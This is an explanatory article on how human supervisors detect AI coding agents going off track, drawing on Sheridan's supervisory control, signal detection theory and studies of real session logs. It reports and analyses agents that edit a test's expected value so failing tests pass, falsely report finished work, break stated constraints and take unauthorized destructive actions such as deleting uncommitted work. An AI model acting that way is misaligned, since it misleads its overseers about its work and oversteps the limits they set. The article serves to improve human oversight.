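# What skills human supervisors need to detect when an AI agent has gone off track

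## What it means for an AI agent to go off track, and what a supervisor must do

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, to reach a goal that a person has set. The agent's supervisor is the person who delegates the work and answers for the result. Most research on supervising agents concerns coding agents, which write and change software. A coding agent may work for minutes or hours between messages from its supervisor. It can go wrong at any point in that time, and often only the supervisor can notice.

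In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix the wrong delivery date that customers in Norway see in their order confirmations, and tells it not to change the database. The agent finds the function that calculates delivery dates and rewrites one line. It misspells a variable name, the shop's automatic tests stop with an error message, and the agent corrects the spelling. The tests now run, but the date is still a day out. The agent rewrites the same line and reruns the tests four times, and gets the same failure each time. Then it writes and runs a script that converts every delivery date in the database to another format, and it changes the date that the failing test expects. All tests now pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed a time-zone error and that Norwegian customers see the correct date, although it has not produced a Norwegian order confirmation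 to check this.

One continuous piece of work like this is a session. It consists of turns, each made up of one message from the person and everything the agent does in response, so all of the trouble above happened in a single turn. The trace is the record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, calls much the same record a "trajectory" and divides it into steps, each with a rationale, an action and an observation.

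The context window is the limited amount of text that an agent's model can take into account at once, and repeated test output uses up a lot of it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, compacts a session automatically as the window fills, and some rules persist only if the user stores them in the right place. An instruction that the developer gave once, early on, may therefore drop out of the window while the developer still remembers it.

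### Off track, or just a mistake

An agent is off track when it is no longer making progress towards what the supervisor asked for, or when it has gone outside the limits the supervisor set. Even if the database script had fixed the wrong dates, the agent would still have been off track, because the developer had ruled out that approach.

The agent in the invented session goes off track in three ways. When it rewrites one line again and again, it is "circling", which means repeating the same or nearly the same actions without progress. When it runs the database script, it is "not listening", which means breaking or forgetting an instruction the supervisor has stated. Its closing report is "confident improvisation", because the agent presents an unchecked result as established.

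The misspelt variable was an ordinary mistake. The tests exposed it, the agent repaired it in the next step, and the developer had nothing to do. While an agent is still working, it is harder to tell an ordinary mistake from going off track, because after one failed test nobody can be sure whether the next step will fix the problem. Nanda and colleagues built software that sends corrections to misbehaving agents, and they noticed that when a correction came late, the agent had sometimes recovered without it. One of their indicators of a loop is the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row, which allows for a retry or two. A supervisor who calls an agent off track is therefore predicting that it won't recover by itself, or will do damage before it does.

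Supervisors must also judge carefully whether extra work is off track. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes drift from ordinary refinement of a task. If an agent debugging a login fault also updates a related security library, it is still pursuing the original objective, but it has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries. That test depends only on the objective. Under the definition used here, the library update would also count as off track if the supervisor had said to leave the libraries alone.

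What the supervisor "asked for" is somewhat ambiguous. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both instructions (what a developer explicitly requests) and intentions (what the developer actually wants), and counts a breakdown only when the developer visibly pushes back. That rule is sensible for reading logs, but it can't define the problem because it leaves out every error the supervisor failed to notice. If the shop's developer misses an error, thanks the agent and closes the session, the logs will show no breakdown.

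### Where detection falls in Sheridan's five stages

People supervised self-running machines long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an account of this work that covers aircraft, power plants and undersea robots. He called it supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the name by analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a machine takes the place of the staff. Because the machine is complex and acts partly on its own, the supervisor cannot know everything that happens in it.

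Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In the shop example, planning means working out what needs fixing and what the agent must leave alone. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions the machine can carry out, which the developer does in the opening message. Monitoring means watching whether the automatic work is satisfactory and making small adjustments. Intervening means stopping the task, starting a different one or taking over by hand. Learning means using the experience to make the next plan; this developer might decide never again to give an agent write access to the live database.

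The stages form loops that run at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once, an intervention usually leads back to teaching, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) later redrew the cycle with seven stages to fit coding agents, but five are enough to show where detection fits.

Detection falls between monitoring and intervening, but the five-stage version doesn't name it. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions and places discovering when the machine "fails or completes its task" between monitoring and intervening. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) puts "diagnosing of problems" in the same position. The separate step is useful because a person can watch without detecting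 anything. The shop's developer could have followed every line of the trace and still accepted the final report. Sheridan's pairing of failure with completion also suits agents, because an agent may announce that it has finished in either case, and the supervisor has to find out which it is.

### Four skills inside detection

Detection can break down in several places, so it helps to divide it into four skills.

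A supervisor must first notice a cue, which is an observable sign that makes them suspect a problem. Examples include a third edit to the same line, a command that touches the database, and a sudden pass after a run of identical failures.

The supervisor then has to choose a diagnostic test, a check whose result would differ if the suspected error were present. Rerunning the shop's tests would be useless, because the agent has changed the expected date and the tests will pass whether or not the fault remains. Asking the agent whether it is sure is probably little better, since it can answer confidently even when its work is wrong. The supervisor could instead place a trial order with an Oslo address and open the confirmation, which would show whether the fault remains.

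Reading the result correctly requires domain expertise, which is knowledge of the task's subject and does not come from long experience with agents. Suppose the confirmation gives 17 May as the delivery date. That looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that 17 May is a public holiday in Norway and that the shop's carrier doesn't deliver on holidays.

Last, the supervisor decides whether to intervene. A script that is about to rewrite a live database calls for an immediate stop, while a clumsy variable name can wait until the agent has finished.

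*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, makes a similar division. Successful monitoring requires that relevant cues be available and that the overseer detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention then requires a person who is able to act and a feasible action that addresses the risk. Whether cues are available depends more on the tools than on the overseer's skill, since experience in reading traces doesn't help if the interface hides them. The framework doesn't treat choosing a test as a separate step, but supervisors of coding agents need that step because they can run the program to produce evidence beyond the cues they already have.

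A study that records only whether people caught an error can't show which skill failed, and the remedies differ. A better display might help someone who overlooked the database command, but it wouldn't help someone who saw the command, reran the altered tests and felt reassured.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Catching a real problem is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging sound work as wrong is a false alarm. Counting only a supervisor's hits is misleading, because someone who objects to everything will catch every problem but also raise a false alarm on every piece of sound work.

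*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people overseeing AI. The theory separately measures sensitivity, which is how well someone tells bad work from good, and the criterion, which is how much evidence that person needs before objecting. A supervisor who starts objecting on less evidence will catch more bad work but also raise more false alarms, with no gain in sensitivity.

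*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of such a shift, though in AI models, not people. The researchers had five language models accept or reject recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied the detail in the account of checking that came with each one. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The evidence needed to expose each error was always visible, so the result is weak evidence about hidden errors. It does show that a reviewer can catch nearly every error while also rejecting nearly all correct work.

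Agents' errors are often rare relative to the number of actions they take, which changes the arithmetic of supervision considerably. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and one supervisor objects often while another objects rarely.

| | Objects often | Objects rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 bad actions) | 9 | 5 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 990 sound actions) | 198 | 17 |
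| Total objections | 207 | 22 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 4% | 23% |
| Share of all actions judged correctly | 80.1% | 97.8% |

The frequent objector catches nearly twice as many bad actions and might seem the sharper judge. The rare objector has far higher accuracy and might seem sharper on that score. In fact the two are equally good at telling bad actions from sound ones. The standard measure of sensitivity is

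$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $FA$ is the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve. For the frequent objector, with rates of 90% and 20%, this gives 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. For the rare objector, with rates of 50% and about 1.7%, it gives 0 + 2.12, the same figure. Only their criteria differ.

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of a supervisor's skill when errors are rare. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a supervisor who never objects will judge 99% of them correctly and catch no errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on people who use AI advice, because measuring their accuracy and how often they agree with the AI does not show whether a design has changed how much evidence they demand.

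Better judgment helps, but the rarity of errors limits how much. A supervisor with the frequent objector's 9 hits and only the infrequent objector's 17 false alarms would have a much higher sensitivity, about 3.4. Even so, 17 of that supervisor's 26 objections would be mistaken, because there are 99 sound actions for every bad one.

Which of the two supervisors in the table does the better job depends on what their errors cost. Say a false alarm wastes one minute. The frequent objector loses 181 more minutes to false alarms than the rare objector, and lets through four fewer bad actions. Objecting often is then worth it if a miss costs more than about 45 minutes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, gives the general rule for checking statements. Applied to actions, it becomes

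$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{bad})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}.$$

Here $V_{CR}$ is the value of correctly letting sound work pass, $V_H$ is the value of a hit, and $C_{FA}$ and $C_M$ are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The supervisor should object when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a bad action as from a sound one. In the example the first fraction is 99. If the second fraction equals 1, only very strong evidence justifies an objection. If a miss is extremely harmful, as with a command that wipes a database, the threshold can fall below 1 and a faint suspicion is enough. A good supervisor therefore adjusts the threshold to the action, and should be much quicker to stop an irreversible command than to question a change that is easy to undo.

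Rare errors also make studies harder to interpret. With 10 bad actions, one lucky catch moves the hit rate by ten percentage points, and a perfect score makes $d'$ infinite unless the researcher applies a correction.

All of this assumes that the supervisor keeps looking and seeks independent evidence. Research on older kinds of automation describes two ways in which people stop doing this, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping effects in which attention plays a central part. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that the lapse must lead to a failure of performance. Complacency mainly makes people worse at noticing cues, as when the database command is on the screen but the developer is reading something else. Automation bias is relying on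 an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. The definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* covers both overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag and following a wrong recommendation. This bias mainly makes people worse at choosing a test, as when the developer reads the agent's report that all tests pass and never places the trial order.

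## How agents went wrong in 20,574 coding sessions

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues published an analysis of 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. No researcher set the tasks or watched the work. The sessions came from 1,639 public repositories, online stores of a software project's files and their history.

Two logging tools recorded the sessions. SpecStory, which saves a developer's chats with an agent as text files inside the project, recorded 14,789 of them between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 come from a dataset introduced in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), whose developers opted in to a logging tool called Entire between January and April 2026. About 12,200 of all the sessions took place in a code editor, such as Cursor, and the other 8,300 or so on the command line, usually with Claude Code.

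These developers chose to make their logs public, and many worked on small projects. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that 67.3% of the repositories in an earlier collection of SpecStory's editor sessions had a single contributor. The median project had 15 commits (saved sets of changes) over four active days. Company codebases, where several people may review an agent's work, hardly appear.

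Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and record every breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or object. Each record had to quote the conversation. A second pass discarded nearly half the records because the quotations didn't support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people then checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). They also rated how completely the model had covered the breakdowns in 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 out of 2. This rating doesn't cover errors that developers let pass without visible objection.

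### Seven forms of failure

GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes into seven forms. Its labels matched those of human experts in 84% of a sample of 100.

| Form of failure | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
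| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to about 130% because an episode can have more than one label. Roughly 70% of episodes have one label and nearly 30% have two. For example, if an agent misunderstands a request and also edits files nobody mentioned, the episode counts under both misread intent and overreach.

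An agent breaks a constraint when it violates an instruction the developer stated outright. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded the job into a full migration workflow. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required.

Misread intent covers cases where a request was open to interpretation and the agent interpreted it wrongly. In one case, a developer asked whether a web page could be paginated. The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. The researchers attribute 44.10% of these episodes to an underspecified request, so the supervisor's wording often contributed to the failure.

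In an inaccurate self-report, the agent gives a false account of its own work. One developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

In the most familiar failure, faulty implementation, the agent attempts the right task but writes incorrect code. When one developer asked for more thorough tests, the agent added a test that expected a function to return 1961, but the function returned 1936.

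An agent can also misdiagnose the project. One developer pasted in error messages that named specific files. The agent said those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at the web host. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files.

Overreach means doing something the developer never requested. For example, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the slides instead of giving the explanation the developer wanted. The developer had wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

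Execution errors are the rarest form. The agent has the right aim but issues a command that cannot work. For example, one agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal did not accept.

### How these forms relate to the three ways of going off track

The cases where the agent broke constraints closely match the description "not listening". Misreading intent is different, because the agent followed one possible reading of what the developer had said.

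The study offers little direct evidence that agents break constraints because they forget them. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context. They attribute 73.68% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction, with no more specific reason visible in the log. Forgetting may account for some of these too, since a log doesn't show what was in the agent's context window, and the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time. Some agents ignored an instruction even after repeated objections, so restating a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

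Confident improvisation includes inaccurate self-reports but is broader, because self-reports cover only an agent's claims about its own work. The agent that said the developer's files didn't exist was also presenting a guess as fact, but that episode counts as a wrong diagnosis.

In 27.56% of the false reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, for instance when it claimed to have met a condition that it hadn't. Allowing for this overlap, about 55% of all episodes involve a broken constraint, a false report or both.

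Circling has no category of its own, probably because the categories describe how an agent's action diverged from what the developer wanted, not how often the agent repeated it. If an agent writes the same faulty fix five times, the label is faulty implementation, with no record of the number of attempts. The method also tends to miss loops. If an agent repeats itself within one turn and then recovers, the developer may not object, and without an objection there is no episode. The researchers also cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping as little as 500 characters per turn in very long sessions. Much of the repetition would be in the part they removed. When they reran 30 sessions without cuts, 81.8% of the episodes found by either method were found by both, but they did not check loops separately.

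One published episode does involve repetition. A developer wanted to let people log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud settings for user accounts in a way that destroyed existing users' data. After the developer objected furiously, it produced further changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The study classifies this as a broken constraint. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which classifies chatbot conversations, has a separate label for loops, "death spiral".

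### What the failures cost, and who corrected them

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust for the developer. Another 8.44% caused easily reversible damage, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent acting without authorization. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

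The boundary between the two milder levels is uncertain, since the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, the lowest figure for any part of the labelling. The finding that severe damage was rare is more reliable, because it held up when the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. That finding doesn't show that the agents were safe to leave alone. Tang and colleagues point out that developers were dealing with these failures as they happened, before the effects could spread. Damage that surfaced weeks after a session ended would also be missing from its log.

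A fix appears in the conversation in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those 1,504 episodes, the fix followed an objection from the developer. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in 2.99%.

The true resolution rate could be far higher than 9.33%. The study labels an episode "unknown" unless the conversation clearly shows that the fix worked, and developers usually move on to their next request without saying that the problem is gone.

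The 91.49% figure shows that an objection preceded nearly all the repairs visible in these episodes. It doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves, because an agent that notices and repairs its own mistake before the developer reacts will normally produce no episode.

Trouble also tends to recur within a repository. The probability that a session contained at least one episode was 0.519 if the previous session in that repository had one, and 0.336 if it did not. Execution errors were especially persistent, perhaps because a wrong assumption about the developer's computer stays wrong until someone corrects it at the source. A bad session is some reason to watch the next one more closely. But the pattern doesn't show that one failure causes another, because some projects are harder than others and some developers object on less evidence, which would make all of their sessions look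 more troubled.

### Command-line agents, and the trend to April 2026

Tang and colleagues found that developers reported more problems when using agents in an editor (0.132 episodes per user turn) than on the command line (0.051). Nearly half of the command-line episodes involved a broken constraint, compared with about a third of those in editors. Faulty implementation was nearly three times as common in editors.

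When command-line agents caused damage, 7.82% of episodes affected something outside the project, such as a live deployment, compared with 1.60% for agents in editors. This is probably because people often use command-line agents to publish software and manage its version history.

The interface may not explain these differences, because the two groups used different agents on different tasks, and the command-line sessions are more recent. The same pattern appeared within the SpecStory data alone, with a somewhat smaller gap in broken constraints (44.75% against 32.26%). Command-line users may also see less of the code while an agent is working, so their lower problem rate could partly reflect errors they overlooked.

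From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell by roughly 0.008 a month, on a linear estimate. Better agents are a likely reason, but command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes per turn, also made up a growing share of the data. That shift would lower the average even if no agent improved.

Over the same period, broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while the shares of faulty implementation, wrong diagnosis and overreach shrank. A category's share can grow even when its count falls. For example, if the total fell from 100 episodes to 60 while the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, the number of broken constraints would fall from 30 to 27.

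The evidence of an increase is stronger for broken constraints than for false reports. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions. The share of false reports also rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant, so the overall increase may partly reflect a change in the mix of sessions. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and completed tasks because they are easier to measure than obedience to a developer's rules or honest reporting. This explanation is plausible, but researchers can't test it with session logs.

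This shift matters to supervisors because the remaining problems are harder to notice. Faulty code often fails a test or produces an error message, but an agent can break a constraint and still deliver a program that runs perfectly, and a false report may be the only thing a busy supervisor reads. To catch these problems, a supervisor can compare the list of changed files with the limits in the original request, or a claim of success with the program's output. The logs record what developers objected to but seldom how they recognised the problem.

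The ranking of failures partly reflects which ones developers mention. Developers usually complain when they see an agent break a rule, but many would fix a small coding error by hand and say nothing. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data capture broken constraints and overreach more completely than minor implementation errors. Faulty code is therefore probably more common than its 17.82% share suggests.

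### How often developers interrupt, object and discard code

The September 2026 version of Baumann and colleagues' dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions, about three times as many as the April version that the misalignment study drew on. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, so most of the steering came from the user.

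The April version of *SWE-chat* reported a combined rate of 44% for interruptions and objections. The September version reported 50%, but it covers many more repositories and a smaller share of its data comes from Claude Code, so the increase doesn't show that agents got worse. Within the September data, both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

The two studies count different things, so an objection in half of all turns can be consistent with 0.051 episodes per turn in the command-line sessions. Baumann and colleagues include messages in which users supply missing context or change their minds, such as by deciding to skip the tests after all. The misalignment study counts only departures from something the developer had asked for, and it may combine several complaints into one episode. The objection labels are also imperfect, since the model that assigned them agreed with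 human judgments on 79% of a sample of 100 messages, even when deciding only whether a message was an objection. The 50% is best read as a measure of how much steering agents receive.

The command an agent uses to leave its planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users apparently read the plan and interrupt the agent before it changes any code.

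Users also discard a lot of what agents write. In the September data, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into commits, up from 44.3% in April. The figure is 65.4% excluding code that the agent itself later rewrote. Users deleted nearly 30% of all agent-written code before committing. Not all of that code was wrong, but users can reject an agent's work by deleting it without saying anything in the chat. Both survival figures are probably too high, because sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely don't reach the dataset.

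The share of agent code that users keep is also a poor measure of its quality. Where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept a larger share of the agents' output, 65.0%, but Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better work or weaker scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in those commits, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the committed code. A third of the scanner's findings came from a single rule about build settings, so many may be minor. Still, users objected about equally often in both kinds of session, which suggests that more weaknesses did not lead to more objections.

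### Why the logs cannot give a miss rate

Tang and colleagues counted only problems that drew an objection, so the number of problems developers missed is unknown. If all 16,118 episodes were real problems, the same data would fit a miss rate of about 10% (another 1,800 missed) or 50% (another 16,118 missed).

Other research suggests that many failures could be missing from the count. Potts and Sudhof had a language model judge 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 50% among those with more than one user message.

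Neither percentage applies to coding agents, because the chatbots were older and did not act on a codebase, and users were more likely to react visibly to failures in software development than in other common subjects. A silent user may also have noticed the problem and left. To measure missed errors directly, researchers need sessions in which they know where the errors are, because they either planted them or checked the agent's work independently.

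## The signs experienced developers look for

Three research teams interviewed experienced developers or watched them work, and their findings help to show how supervisors recognise trouble.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so one company's habits heavily influence the results. On production software, the developers usually gave agents small jobs that took a minute or less.

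Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. The 13 worked on their own tasks and then answered questions for half an hour. The team emailed the survey to people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub. Only 6% replied, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

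Park and colleagues watched 19 developers work with agents for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. The diagrams may lean towards Sheridan's five stages, because the researchers explained his account before the developers drew them. The researchers also picked the threads that discussed supervision most, which probably favours people with elaborate routines.

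All three studies record what developers said they look for or what they did while a researcher watched. None planted errors or counted how often a cue was right, so they can't provide rates of hits, misses or false alarms, and a cue that many developers mention may still be a poor one.

A more recent survey is a partial check on the 2025 material, though it also relies on self-reports. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They kept only about a third of submissions, mostly because the other respondents had answered implausibly fast.

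### Seven stages, and why watching differs from reviewing

Park and colleagues include the first round of Sheridan's teaching stage in planning, because a developer can write the plan in ordinary language and give it directly to the agent. Their version of the cycle has seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the criteria for success, often over several drafts |
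| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Review | Checks the finished work against the request |
| Teach | Sends the agent a correction |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in instruction files or automatic checks for later tasks |

Developers can switch between monitoring and waiting during a single run. If they notice a fundamental problem while the agent is working, they stop it and go back to planning. Once the agent finishes, they review the result, and any error they find leads to a correction and another review.

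Sheridan's monitoring stage covers both watching a run and judging its result. The developers in the study separated the two and described waiting as its own stage. Watching and reviewing reveal different evidence. Someone who watches can see an agent try the same fix five times. The finished code may contain only the fifth attempt, so a developer who was waiting won't know about the other four without opening the trace. Other problems show up only in review. One participant explained that a plan can't capture everything a developer wants, and the agent fills some of the gaps by guessing.

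Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their participants rarely watched agents in real time. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small, so a developer lost little by waiting a minute for the result.

Watching was more common in the other samples. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers, four of whom followed the agent's reasoning, and 57% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said they watch the output and intervene when needed. These figures don't establish a trend, because the samples differ and "watching" could mean anything from glancing to reading closely.

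### Circling

The clearest sign that an agent is going in circles is the same command, edit or error message appearing repeatedly. Nanda and colleagues also list repeated edits to one file and long stretches of reasoning without progress. One of their examples is an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file.

Some loops are harder to spot because no two consecutive actions match. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a case in which the coding agent AIDE fixed bug A but introduced bug B, then brought back bug A while fixing B. The repetition is visible in the sequence of error messages, but not to someone who looks only at the latest edit, which seems new each time.

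AIDE repeated failed repairs because each repair prompt included only the attempt being repaired, so it had no record of earlier failures. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents' errors, traces repeated edits to poor memory of previous steps or to a wrong diagnosis.

A record of a failed tool call can also make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found this effect in six small language models when the transcript included the failed call and its error message. Across a fixed set of four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Telling the models not to repeat it didn't help. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding agents, and the tendency to copy weakened as the models got larger.

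At first, an ordinary retry looks much like the repetition of a stuck agent, and normal debugging also involves many edits to one file and many runs of one test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes temporary failures, such as a command that fails once and then works, from barriers that no retry can remove, such as a file system the agent isn't allowed to write to.

To tell whether an agent is making progress or stuck, a developer can check whether anything has changed between attempts. If the error message is different, or the agent has ruled out a possible cause, it is probably making progress. If the same error persists after three different explanations, the agent is probably stuck. It also helps to ask the agent to print the value its latest theory depends on before it edits anything else.

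Developers who recognise the real cause often interrupt and supply it. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a programmer with more than 20 years' experience recalls an agent that blamed a failed build on a processor setting, when the actual problem was a folder of files built for the wrong type of processor. The programmer had met this problem many times and used that domain expertise to redirect the agent quickly.

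### Not listening

Developers can usually spot a broken instruction from a file name or a command. The agent edits a file it was told not to touch, installs an unwanted package, or starts building when asked only for a plan. Eight of the 13 developers observed by Huang and colleagues said that agents may do more than asked, for example by creating extra files or rewriting whole sections of code. In the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents gave unrequested changes as a reason for intervening. Only a misunderstood task or wrong direction (65%) and an unsuitable or overcomplicated approach (54%) were more common reasons.

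One possible cause is compaction, because a summary of a long session tends to keep the description of the task better than the limits on it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as specifications of what to build.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an email agent whose user asked which emails to delete and told it not to act yet. When the session was compacted, the summary left out that condition. The user then asked the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails. A missing condition like this is easy to overlook because the agent is still working on the right task, so it is a good idea to restate the limits after a notice that the session has been compacted.

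Agents also drop rules when the session is still short. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most with a configuration file that required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a specific comment. The length of the file and the position of the rule within it made no detectable difference to compliance. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function, though not steadily, and the agent typically first omitted the comment at the fourth function. Finding the comment in the first function is therefore weak evidence that the agent will include it in the tenth.

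Necessary supporting work can look like disobedience. If a developer asks for a new field on a web page and doesn't mention the database, the agent may have to change the database to store what people enter. The list of changed files shows whether the agent touched anything the developer had ruled out. If it didn't, the developer can consider whether the task was possible without the extra change.

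Asking the agent to list its current limits may also help identify the cause. If it leaves out the rule it just broke, restating the rule may be enough, but if it includes the rule, another reminder is less likely to work.

Developers usually undo the change or tell the agent to, and some then try to make the limit harder to ignore. One Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues writes a one-line definition of "done" before each task, saying that a particular test must pass and nothing outside a particular file may change, so anything else the agent attempts counts as off track. Others use hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. Hooks run even when the agent neglects a written rule, which can happen as its context fills up.

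### Confident improvisation

Confident improvisation may look exactly like good work. The agent names a cause without hesitation, or says it has finished and gives a tidy summary. One participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that about 10% of agents' explanations for their actions were wrong, with no drop in confidence to warn the reader.

One sign is a claim with no evidence behind it. For example, an agent may report that a page loads correctly when the trace shows that it never opened the page. Another sign is a mention of something that doesn't exist, such as a class that appears nowhere in the code. In the 2026 survey, 41% of users said that agents often claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

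Sometimes an agent runs a check but doesn't use the result. *MIRAGE-Bench* describes an agent that edited code and ran a script to reproduce the original bug, then submitted its fix without comparing the script's output before and after the edit. Other agents submitted code despite visible errors.

Accurate and inaccurate reports can sound equally confident, so tone is nearly useless for telling them apart. Developers can also mistake honesty for failure. In an example from *Knowing When to Stop*, an agent adds a fix for a crash, finds that it can't read the test files, and reports that it couldn't verify the fix. The work is incomplete, but the agent hasn't presented a guess as fact.

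To check an agent's confident report, a developer can look for the output that supports each important claim and then use the feature in a way the agent didn't test. One developer observed by Park and colleagues first counts the passing tests and then tries the feature by hand, clicking at random. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) shows why the second step can matter. After an agent redesigned some web pages, 543 tests passed and none failed. Meiklejohn then opened the live site and found a solid black rectangle at the top of the page and cards that didn't respond to clicks.

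When developers find such an error, they either report it to the agent or fix it by hand, which is often quicker for small changes. If the agent fixes it, the developer has to review the work again, since the agent may have changed more than the faulty part.

### Indirect cues, and how they age

Three of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on signs that don't require reading the trace, such as an unusually long run or an unusually large number of turns. One had noticed that after half an hour or an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

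A developer can notice signs like these with almost no effort while waiting. But they don't show what is wrong, and a slow test suite or a large download can also make a run long. The last few steps of the trace should show whether the agent is waiting for a program, working on something new or repeating itself.

An unexpectedly large set of changes is another easily spotted warning sign. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents paid extra attention to whether changes were larger or more complex than necessary when reviewing proposed changes with a lot of AI-written code.

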